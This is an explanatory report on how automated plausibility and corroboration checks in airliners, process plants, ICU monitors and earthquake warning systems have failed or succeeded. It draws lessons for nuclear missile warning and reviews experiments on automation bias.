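On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany as flight 888T took off from Perpignan, in southern France, so that its crew could check its systems before returning it to its owner. *Information Sheet I*, from the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes what happened. At 32,000 feet two of the three angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving for the rest of the flight. Later the crew slowed the aircraft to check the software that should prevent a stall. They lost control, and all seven people on board died.

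The two sensors failed for the same reason. According to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), an aviation news report, technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and water got into two of them and froze at altitude.

Aircraft of this family compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject any that differs by more than a set amount. As long as units 1 and 2 both pass, the flight control computers use only those two. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigators, describes this rule in its account of a later incident. If two sensors freeze at 4 degrees while the third correctly reads 13, the average is 7. The frozen sensors are 3 degrees from the average and the working one is 6, so the working sensor is rejected first. This happens whenever two sensors agree exactly, since the third is then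 always twice as far from the average. The designers had assumed that no two sensors would fail in the same way at the same time.

The voting rule was only one cause of the crash. AIN reports that BEA mainly blamed the pilots' improvised procedures. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by a BEA investigator, described the pilots as "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protections. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they did so at a relatively low altitude and without knowing that the sensors were blocked.

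BEA's final report made recommendations on qualifying equipment and on changes between flight control modes, but the weakness in the rule remained. On 5 November 2014, two of the three sensors on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board froze at about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao, this time causing a false alarm. The angle at which the software acts to prevent a stall gets smaller as an aircraft flies faster, and it soon fell to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers treated the aircraft as close to a stall and pushed its nose down. It was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute before the captain levelled it out by pulling hard on the control stick, and he had to keep pulling for most of the next hour.

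The computers rejected the working sensor about a minute after the descent began, and the aircraft's fault display then listed it as the problem. Technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew switch off that sensor's unit if necessary. The crew tried this, and nothing changed. The technicians suggested that the two agreeing sensors might be frozen only after they had studied the individual readings. The crew then switched off the unit for one of those two sensors, which also turned off the stall protection. The controls returned to normal, but the diagnosis had taken 48 minutes.

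Airbus responded with a procedure for crews to switch off two of the three units in such cases, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, made it mandatory on 9 December 2014. This deliberately disables the protection, because the computer can't identify which sensors are correct. Airbus was still working on a permanent fix when BFU published its report.

### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

*In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian accident investigators, the ATSB, found that one of three air data units on Qantas flight 72, from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, began sending brief false values, or spikes. The other two worked normally throughout. The faulty unit had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, so that a number describing something else arrived as an angle of attack. It did not mark these values as invalid.

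The flight control computers on this Airbus A330 had a filter for false values. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either differed significantly from the other two sensors, the computers used a remembered value instead for 1.2 seconds. The filter could handle a single spike, but not several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. About two minutes after the unit began to fail, the computers pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, throwing people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

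The designers do not seem to have considered a fault that recurred at an interval that would cause a failure. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in the early 1990s all missed it. It caused one accident in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and the ATSB noted that this rate was within the limit the certification rules set for a failure of that severity.

Taking the middle of the three readings would have filtered out the spikes, because when two healthy sensors agree, the middle value is either one of their readings or lies between them. It would have failed on the XL Airways flight, where the middle reading would have come from a frozen sensor. Airbus redesigned the software, and according to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), wrong data from any one unit no longer affect it. This assurance does not cover two units that are wrong at the same time.

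### A stall warning that stopped during a stall

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up until the A330 stalled. Its angle of attack reached 40 degrees.

The rule in this case was a plausibility check. Angle-of-attack sensors are small vanes that turn in the airflow, so their readings are unreliable in slow air. The computers therefore treated the angle from each of the three air data units as invalid if that unit's measured speed was below 60 knots. If all three were invalid, the stall warning stopped. This prevented spurious warnings and was reasonable as long as a measured speed below 60 knots meant the aircraft was moving slowly.

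By the time the aircraft was deep in the stall, the ice had probably cleared, because the displayed speeds had been wrong for about a minute at most. But the stall now made air reach the probes at such a steep angle that they measured far too little speed. The readings repeatedly fell below 60 knots, which turned off the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

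FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that Air France complained to EASA about the "misleading stopping and starting" of the stall warning. A source quoted in another FlightGlobal article answered that a crew should react at once, and that an aircraft at such angles is "clearly far out of the flight envelope". This is a fair criticism of the pilots, since the warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without either of them mentioning it, but it is a weaker defence of the rule, because crews most need a stall warning when they have already made a mistake. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when it was probably too late to save the aircraft, and had to work out what was happening while the alarm switched on and off.

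The crew also received no message that the computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed and had stopped using them. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, along with a rapid series of other messages.

Most of the changes that followed were to the probes and training. Within two weeks, Air France had replaced its last probes of the model involved. EASA banned that model from A330s and A340s. In 2012 the investigators asked EASA to review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds, and to consider requiring a dedicated warning when computers find that sensors disagree.

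### One sensor, and then two

On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, with no vote between sensors. When the angle was high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, so that the controls would feel to the pilot as regulations require. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash of October 2018, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, says that relying on one sensor made MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor". The Lion Air crash killed 189 people, and the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX in March 2019 killed 157.

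In *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, explained how one bad sensor could do so much damage. Each time the pilots corrected the nose with the electric trim switch and then released the switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the tail by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. The movements added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column alone.

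A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody had noticed. The aircraft had a second sensor, and Boeing had intended every cockpit to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two differed. But the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

The redesign included several changes:

- The computers use both sensors, and MCAS cannot use a reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees.
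- MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- A limit on its commands leaves the pilots enough control to fly with the column alone.
- The disagreement message is standard on every aircraft.

With only two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right. Turning MCAS off when they disagree is acceptable because it matters only in unusual conditions, such as an approaching stall. The 5.5-degree comparison would miss two sensors that froze together, as on the XL Airways flight, but MCAS's other limits would still apply, so one wrong activation should be survivable.

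In four of the five flights, something that the computers had not used in the right way could have exposed the error:

| Flight | Units that were wrong | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| XL Airways 888T | 2 of 3 angle sensors | The two sensors had stopped moving entirely |
| A321 from Bilbao | 2 of 3 angle sensors | The same |
| Qantas 72 | 1 of 3 air data units | The other two units were steady and agreed |
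| Air France 447 | All 3 speed measurements | The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| Lion Air 610 | 1 of 2 angle sensors | The second sensor |

Qantas 72 is the exception, because its computers did compare the three units but went back to using the faulty one too soon. In the American nuclear alarms, a computer also already had the evidence that the alarms were false. A check for sensors whose readings have stopped changing would be easy to write, but someone has to anticipate that failure first.

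### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, and upset several processing units. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people but killed no one, and rebuilding cost about £48 million. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that operators had kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open.

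In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. The plant's control system could produce 2,040 different alarms, and 87% of them had high priority, so the operators could learn almost nothing from an alarm's priority. Most of the 275 alarms were probably accurate, but the operators could not find the few that mattered.

Comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it would have shown that the valve could not be open. The regulator recommended that control room displays give operators an overview that includes this kind of balance. This is a plausibility check based on physics, but it is meant to help people understand what is happening, not to silence an alarm.

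Three documents now guide most alarm systems in the process industries. EEMUA 191 is a British guide first published in 1999. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from 2009, and IEC 62682 is the international standard that followed it in 2014. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator, so anything that needs no response should not be an alarm at all. The guides also give target numbers:

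| Measure | Guidance | Milford Haven |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator in normal running | About one every ten minutes | Not comparable |
| Alarms in ten minutes after an upset | No more than about ten | About 260, shared by two operators |
| Share of alarms with the highest priority | About 5% | 87% |

Plants rank alarms by how bad the consequences would be and how quickly the operator must act. They also suppress some alarms. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time, and it then returns automatically. Designers can program the system to hide alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have switched off. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service while they repair its sensor. Under the standards, the system should keep a list of all suppressed alarms for operators to see.

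Designers can also require a reading to stay abnormal for a set time before the alarm sounds. ISA-18.2 has suggested about 15 seconds for flow and pressure and 60 seconds for temperature and level. A 15-second delay would have suppressed NORAD's alarm of 28 May 1980, which lasted six seconds, but not the one on 3 June. As on Qantas 72, a time filter works only for faults shorter than the designers allowed for.

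### What carries over to missile warning

NORAD crews have not usually faced floods of alarms. In the first half of 1980 they averaged about 12 conferences a day, less than a tenth of the roughly 150 alarms a day given as acceptable for one operator in ISA-18.2. But a real attack, or a computer fault that looks like one, would produce hundreds of detections at once, and a regional war with large salvos could too. Grouping detections that seem to share a cause into a single report would help. The Soviet grades similarly covered an attack with one description, "a massive launch".

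Ranking alarms by consequences and time available is less useful in missile warning, because every warning of a nuclear attack belongs in the top category. Alarm standards also treat false alarms mainly as defects for engineers to repair, whereas nearly every missile warning alarm is harmless even when the equipment works perfectly. A warning crew mostly needs to know how likely an alarm is to be true, and a plant's priority system does not provide that.

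Plants and airliners also benefit from much more operating experience than missile warning systems have. ATSB could say that the Qantas failure had happened once in 28 million flight hours because about a thousand aircraft had been flying for years. One missile warning system running day and night would need almost 3,200 years to accumulate as many hours. Warning crews see real launches every day, so they have good evidence of how well their sensors detect missiles, but they have no such record for a nuclear attack.

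The other major advantage aircraft and plants have over warning systems is a safe state to fall back on. A plant can shut down, an Airbus can switch to a simpler flight control mode, and a 737 MAX can fly without MCAS. Regulators could also ground the whole MAX fleet, and American authorities kept it on the ground for 20 months while Boeing and the FAA tested the changes, whereas no government could turn off its warning system for that long.

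Plant engineers usually wire a safety sensor so that a broken cable counts as a vote to shut down, because an unnecessary shutdown is safe. The same practice is dangerous in missile warning. If an unexplained loss of a sensor counts as a sign of attack, as Blair said it did at NORAD in a crisis, a fault pushes leaders toward the more dangerous action.

Waiting is the closest thing to a safe state in missile warning. Leaders whose forces would survive the wait can respond to disagreeing sensors much as the 737 MAX now does, by taking no drastic action until the disagreement is resolved.

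The FAA's review of the MAX suggests two other lessons that apply even without a safe state. The agency required that continued safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew responds. Nuclear warning still depends on a quick response, as it did in 1980, when officers had to doubt the alarms within minutes. The limits on MCAS also show how to contain a wrong signal that nobody has recognised as wrong. Strategic Air Command applied a similar limit in June 1980, when its crews started their engines but did not take off, whereas Pacific Command's airborne command post did. A written rule could set the most drastic step permitted at each level of evidence. Unlike a rule for rejecting alarms, it would still help when every sensor was wrong.

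## Measured results from hospital alarms and earthquake warnings

Accident reports describe the occasions when a check failed, so they can't show how often checks work. To measure how well a rule works, engineers need many alarms that they can later classify as true or false. Intensive care units produce thousands of these, and earthquake networks issue hundreds of forecasts a year that seismologists can compare with the shaking that followed.

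### Checking a heart alarm against the pulse

A bedside monitor uses electrodes on the skin to record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG). If the patient moves or an electrode comes loose, the trace may go flat, and the monitor may sound an alarm for a stopped heart. Many intensive care patients also have a tube in an artery that measures blood pressure, which rises with each heartbeat. Others wear a clip that detects the pulse with light. A loose electrode affects neither, so a program can check an ECG alarm against the pulse, much as a warning crew compares infrared with radar.

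In *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias*, Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues (2008) tested such a program on recordings from one hospital. At least two reviewers checked each of 5,386 alarms for life-threatening arrhythmias, from 447 patients, and judged 42.7% of them false.

The program examines 17 seconds of the blood pressure trace, 13 from before the alarm and 4 from after it. The four-second delay is within the ten seconds that the industry standard allows for an alarm to sound. For asystole (a stopped heart), the program suppresses the alarm if no gap between pulses exceeds three seconds. For a heart that is too fast or too slow, it compares the rate calculated from the pulses with the monitor's limit. If the trace is too noisy to judge a fast rhythm, the program lets the alarm sound, whereas a rule requiring both sensors to agree would silence the alarm if the second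 sensor were broken.

| Alarm | Number | Share that were false | False alarms removed | Real alarms wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 579 | 90.7% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Extremely slow heartbeat | 717 | 29.3% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Extremely fast heartbeat | about 1,870 | 23.1% | 63.7% | 0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (quivering) | about 310 | 79.6% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast, abnormal beats) | about 1,900 | 46.6% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

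Overall, the program removed 59.7% of false alarms, but it would also have silenced about 95 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, as the last row shows. The pulse is probably a poor check on this alarm because a run of five abnormal beats at 100 a minute is enough to set it off, and the heart may pump almost normally throughout. Aboukhalil and colleagues suggested using the program for every alarm except this one.

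The zeros are limited evidence of safety, partly because only 54 of the asystole alarms were real. A program that kept all 54 could still suppress up to 5.4% of real asystole alarms in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers had also tuned the program on about half of the alarms, choosing settings that lost as few real ones as possible. Nearly four in ten of the asystole alarms that the program let through would still have been false.

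An earlier version by the same group removed every false alarm and kept every real one among 89 alarms from 21 patients. A test on 60 times as many alarms did not reproduce that result. Filters of this kind also cannot recover an event that the monitor never reported. Aboukhalil and colleagues thought their recordings probably contained 200 to 300 such missed events.

### A contest with hidden answers

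The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015 gave research teams the same problem. Clifford et al. (2016), in *False alarm reduction in critical care*, describe how the organisers collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, released 750 for training and kept 500 hidden for the test. They scored the 38 teams with this formula:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

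TP is the number of real alarms a program kept, TN the false alarms it removed, FP the false alarms it kept, and FN the real alarms it removed. Removing a real alarm counted five times as much as keeping a false one.

| Entry | False alarms removed | Real alarms wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring team, deciding at once | 88% | 8% |
| Same team, with 30 more seconds of data | 88% | 5% |
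| Another team, deciding at once | 77% | 6% |
| That other team, with 30 more seconds | 80% | 1% |
| Vote of the 13 best programs, deciding at once | 90% | 6% |
| Same vote, with 30 more seconds | 94% | 6% |

Waiting 30 seconds kept most real alarms, but that is a long delay if a heart has stopped. Voting helped only when the programs voting were good. A majority vote of all 38 teams' programs scored about 60, well below each of the ten best programs.

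The best scores again varied by type of alarm: 100 for extremely fast heartbeats, 97.4 for asystole, 93.8 for extremely slow heartbeats, 88.7 for ventricular fibrillation and 76.7 for ventricular tachycardia. The hidden set contained only six real cases of ventricular fibrillation and five false alarms for extremely fast heartbeats, so the scores for those two types are based on very little data.

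### Whether hospitals use such filters

*False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* compared GE's 2012 monitor software with a 2003 version on the same recordings and found that the newer version produced 66% fewer false alarms, with no loss of real events. The improvement came from better processing of the ECG alone. The comparison left out 24 patients whose monitor settings or heart conditions had caused 81.3% of the false alarms, which suggests that correcting a few settings might have prevented more false alarms than either version.

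A second kind of sensor may also matter less than it seems. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), reviewers could classify 94% of 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by looking only at all seven ECG leads, which are different electrical views of the same heart. The hospital Aboukhalil and colleagues studied had set its monitors to analyse only one lead.

GE was awaiting regulatory clearance in 2008 for a program that checks ECG alarms against other pulse signals, so the idea has reached commercial products. The contest programs seem to have a weaker record outside the laboratory, since their published results come from recordings and no hospital appears to have reported a trial on live patients. A 2022 review, *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, found 28 publications on avoiding false heart-rhythm alarms,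 20 of which came from the contest and so relied on the same 1,250 alarms.

The newest results are mostly for other devices. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (2026) combined a wearable ECG with a motion sensor and cut the false positive rate from 14.0% to 4.7%. At 100,000 heartbeats a day, the lower rate would still produce about 4,700 false alarms, although requiring five abnormal beats in a row would reduce that to fewer than 500. A wrist device described in *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* (2026) gave three false alerts, but its patients were sedated and lying still. Neither result can be compared directly with the 2015 scores.

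### Why earthquake networks wait for another station

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves and slower, more destructive ones. Seismometers near the source can detect the fast waves early enough for an alert to reach more distant places before the destructive waves do. The destructive waves travel at roughly 3.5 km per second, so each second of delay in sending the alert adds about 3.5 km to the radius of the area it reaches too late.

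Japan's network handles this tradeoff with two products. The Japan Meteorological Agency issues a "forecast" even if only one station has detected shaking, and factories use it to stop machinery quickly, according to the agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016). The agency's *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016) explains that, to protect against noise, it sends a public "warning" only if at least two stations have detected shaking.

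The agency's *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会 技術部会（第8回）資料* (2018), a paper for its technical panel, gives delays for the nine public warnings between February 2017 and January 2018. The median delay after detection was 4.3 seconds for the first forecast and 6.6 seconds for the first warning. The difference is 2.3 seconds, in which the shaking travels about 8 km. This overstates the delay from requiring a second station, because some of it came from waiting for the estimated magnitude to grow.

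The agency could use a stricter rule for stations on the sea floor because, as with ICBMs compared with submarine missiles, a threat that starts farther away leaves more time for corroboration. Strong shaking can tilt these instruments and exaggerate their readings, so the agency proposed waiting for three of them and discarding the two highest estimates of magnitude. The extra wait was only a few seconds for earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more. Inside the sea-floor network, warnings would still come about five seconds earlier than with land stations alone, according to the agency's *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会技術部会（第９回）の報告* (2019).

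The agency warns the public when it expects shaking of at least "5 lower" on Japan's intensity scale, which runs from 0 to 7. In the panel's figures, four of the nine warnings were followed by shaking that strong, and the shaking fell one step short in four of the other five. Another four earthquakes reached the threshold without a warning, so the system warned of half the strong earthquakes that year.

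In March 2018 the agency added a method that works in the opposite way to a corroboration rule. It predicts shaking at a place from the shaking already measured within 30 km, and the system issues a warning if the prediction from either this method or the older one reaches the threshold. Over the next ten months, four warnings came from the new method alone. Shaking reached the threshold in three of those earthquakes, so the older method would have missed them. The new method also produced more overestimates near the source of an earthquake.

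### Five false or exaggerated alerts

| Date | What the system reported | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2013 | Magnitude 7.8, public warning | A magnitude 2.3 earthquake, plus noise from a sea-floor sensor |
| 1 August 2016 | Magnitude 9.1, forecast only | A power fault at one station |
| 5 January 2018 | Magnitude 6.4, public warning | Two small earthquakes about 400 km apart |
| 30 July 2020 | Magnitude 7.3, public warning | A magnitude 5.8 earthquake in a different place |
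| 4 December 2025 | Magnitude 5.9 in Nevada, public alert | No earthquake |

The two-station rule prevented a public warning in August 2016, when only one station, at Futtsu near Tokyo, had reported shaking. The agency cancelled the forecast after 15 seconds. But some companies passed the forecast on to the public anyway, so the rule did not protect the people they alerted. In a letter to those companies, *緊急地震速報（予報）の適切な取り扱いの徹底について* (2016), the agency reminded them not to use single-station forecasts to alert people.

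The agency also decided to reject physically impossible readings and to cap the magnitude its software could report. The cap left little margin, because the false magnitude of 9.1 was barely above the 9.0 of the real March 2011 earthquake. In the meantime, the agency stopped using 15 stations with the same type of power unit. This could delay detection of a nearby shallow earthquake by up to four seconds, according to the agency's *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016).

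The rule had not helped in 2013, because three stations had detected a tiny earthquake when the noise arrived. The agency's *平成25年8月8日の過大予測事例への対応について* (2014) traces the noise to a relay station that stamped sea-floor data with the wrong time. The software replaced the mistimed data with zeros. The sensor's normal reading was not exactly zero, so the change looked like a violent jolt. The warning affected more than 400,000 rail passengers. Engineers replaced the hardware and changed the software to discard mistimed data.

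### The rule that merged two earthquakes

The 2018 case is the closest parallel to NORAD's software trap. *How to improve earthquake early warning for multiple simultaneous earthquakes* (2018) reports that Japan's system gave more than 40 false alarms in the two months after the great earthquake of March 2011, partly because it confused aftershocks that happened at about the same time. In December 2016 the agency introduced a method for separating them, with a rule for merging events so that one large earthquake would not appear as several. The agency had checked this rule on many of the false alarms since 2011.

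On 5 January 2018, earthquakes of about magnitude 4 struck Toyama, on the west coast, and the sea off Ibaraki, on the east coast, within three seconds of each other. The new method separated them correctly. Under the merging rule, however, 66.7% of the station reports could belong to either earthquake. This exceeded the rule's 50% limit, so it deleted the Ibaraki event.

An older method located the Ibaraki earthquake again, but another program treated any two sources within 500 km of each other as one event. It moved the location to Ibaraki but kept the shaking measured near Toyama. Only a large earthquake could have shaken Toyama that much from 400 km away, so the software calculated a magnitude of 6.4. Of the 15 areas warned, 14 had only weak shaking or none.

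The agency then added a plausibility check that compares the estimated magnitude with readings from the stations nearest the supposed source. It also changed the software to ignore readings that arrived at the wrong time for that source. When engineers replayed the January data through the revised software, it issued no warning.

That replay showed that the revisions corrected the failure they were written for. In July 2020, an earthquake struck near the island of Torishima, but the system placed it much too close to Tokyo and used a reading from a station more than 800 km from that wrong location. It warned 15 prefectures, but no measurable shaking occurred in any of them. In response, the agency excluded stations more than 700 km from the estimated source, according to its *緊急地震速報の緊急的な改善策の実施について* (2020).

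### Five stations that agreed on nothing

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the American west coast, requires at least four sensors to detect shaking before it issues an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). On 4 December 2025, five sensors reported shaking and the system issued a false alert. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), which operates ShakeAlert, gives preliminary findings in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three stations gave false readings because of one communications fault between Reno and the processing centers. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise.

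This was a common-cause failure combined with chance overlaps. If the software had counted the three stations with the shared fault as one, it would have had only three independent reports, one too few for an alert. Staff on watch checked the data and withdrew the alert, but phones had already received it. USGS acknowledged that the existing safeguards "proved insufficient" and plans to change how the software recognises false triggers, but hasn't published the details. ShakeAlert's operations leader told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it was the first completely false alert the system had delivered because of a problem in the field.

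All four public alerts in the table satisfied the rule requiring several stations, each in a different way. Hospital filters fail more predictably, because loose electrodes and restless patients cause the same few kinds of noise thousands of times. But the contest organisers drew the hidden alarms from the same collection as the training alarms, so the scores measure how the programs handle new patients, not how they would handle a new monitor with its own faults.

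Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the earthquake cases because the agency explains its failures but does not publish a count of the false warnings its rules prevented. The 2016 method ran for almost 13 months before its first inappropriate warning, whereas the older system gave more than 40 false alarms in the two months after the March 2011 earthquake. However, the new method started in a period with far fewer aftershocks. Missile warning resembles the earthquake networks more than hospital alarms do, because its false alarms tend to come from rare combinations of faults and real events.

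### No real attacks to score against

Engineers can measure the errors of hospital filters and earthquake rules because real heart emergencies and earthquakes keep happening. No early warning system has ever detected a nuclear attack, so the records contain false alarms but no real attacks. Designers can calculate how many past false alarms a rule would have rejected, but not how many real attacks it would reject.

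A program that calls every alarm false would score about 30 on the contest's hidden set, because it would silence 157 real alarms. The same formula would give it a perfect 100 on the seven nuclear alarms from 1960 to 1985, because all seven were false.

The lack of real attacks also makes it impossible to tune a rule safely. When Aboukhalil and colleagues adjusted the asystole check, they raised the required gap between pulses from one second to three, which removed more and more false alarms. Longer gaps removed still more but also silenced real cardiac arrests, so they stopped at three seconds. Without real arrests in the data, every increase would have looked like an improvement.

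More real events narrow the uncertainty, as this calculation shows for a rule that has missed none so far:

| Real events, none missed | Highest miss rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 507 (extremely slow heartbeats in the 2008 study) | 0.6% |
| 54 (asystoles in the same study) | 5.4% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 (nuclear attacks) | 100% |

Test launches and space launches are only a partial substitute for real attacks, because they can't show whether a rule would recognise an attack by an enemy who is also jamming radars or firing from an unexpected direction. Regional warning rules are easier to check, since short-range missiles strike real targets in wars and commanders could compare the rules against those strikes. But regional rules are more lenient than strategic ones, so the results would not apply directly to strategic warning. Simulated attacks can test strategic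 rules, but only against attacks their designers imagine.

A claim that a corroboration rule for nuclear warning is "99% accurate" can therefore only mean that it rejects 99% of some set of false alarms or does well in simulations. Its designers should report the miss rate separately and label it an assumption. The 99% detection rate in the two-sensor example was such an assumption.

Warning centers could measure fairly quickly how many harmless detections a sceptical rule rejects. Before adopting its new method in 2018, the Japanese agency ran it alongside the live system for almost three months, during which the live system issued forecasts for 149 events. Warning centers could test a sceptical rule the same way, without letting it block anything. Unless an attack came during the trial, they could not measure how often the rule would reject a real one.

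## Experiments on whether automated checks change operators' doubt

A trial that runs a skeptical rule alongside the live system would show how the rule treats harmless detections, but not how the crew behaves once the rule starts blocking them. Officers who know a machine has already compared the sensors may look at them less. They may also take each warning more seriously, because fewer false ones reach them. Psychologists have studied both effects for decades, mostly with students in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

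Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it right.

A corroboration rule could encourage any of these. If it lets a false warning through, officers may believe the warning because it passed the check. If it suppresses a real one, they may see no reason to look for it. And if the rule has let through several false warnings before, they may dismiss a true one.

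### A simulated flight with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known comparison of people working with and without a computerised aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told this half that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

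| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the monitor was right | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events the monitor did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 false instructions from the monitor | 3.9 followed | None given |
| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The students with the monitor missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. The students with the monitor also followed 65% of the false instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although an instrument they knew to be accurate was on the same screen.

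The students with the monitor still did better overall than those without it, giving about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. That holds if all mistakes are equally bad. But if a mistake made when the monitor is wrong does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the students without it did better. In nuclear warning, believing a machine's one serious error could do far more harm than that.

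The students somewhat distrusted the monitor, but this evidently didn't make them check. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task tended to follow more false instructions (a correlation of 0.66), while those who thought it often gave wrong instructions followed fewer. These figures come from only 39 people and can't show whether the feeling or the behaviour came first.

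Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming cues that had not been there, which is a reason to be cautious about operators' later accounts of why they believed a machine.

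Skitka's group then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, though that student's attention was divided because they also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, nor did training students that they must verify. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed 2.6 of the six false instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that "over-reliance" has several causes, and that training and new procedures do not address all of them.

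### Acting on an alarm and relaxing in its absence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means doing nothing while it is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, explain that Meyer expected false alarms to weaken compliance and missed events to weaken reliance, with the two effects largely independent. Later experiments only partly support this, because in some of them false alarms also weakened reliance.

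On Meyer's account, a corroboration rule should make a crew more compliant with warnings because it removes false alarms. It also adds misses, which should make the crew trust silence less, but only if the crew learns of them. Nuclear warning crews have never had a missed attack to learn from, so nothing would correct them if they trusted a quiet screen too much.

Manzey and colleagues tested both kinds of dependence on 256 students in four experiments. The students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where a detector showed a red light for a bad container and a green light for a good one. The detector always flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of bad containers from roughly 5% to 82%, which changed the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%. The students also had other paid work to do at the same time.

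In one experiment the students had no means of checking an alarm. In another they could open a display of the raw data, which was always right and took about eight seconds to use. A later version gave them the same display but added a third task to their workload. The table shows what the students most often did:

| Share of alarms that were true | No way to check | Could check | Could check, but busier |
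|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored the alarm | Checked it | Ignored it |
| 30% | Split between ignoring and sometimes obeying | Checked it | Checked it |
| 50% | Split between ignoring and sometimes obeying | Checked it | Checked it |
| 70% | Obeyed it | Checked it | Obeyed it |
| 90% | Obeyed it | Obeyed it | Obeyed it |

Without raw data, 16 of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time ignored more than 90% of them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring the alarms was sensible here because the payments penalized misses and false alarms equally and the students could not tell which alarms were true. With raw data, the effect almost vanished, and no student ignored 90% of alarms.

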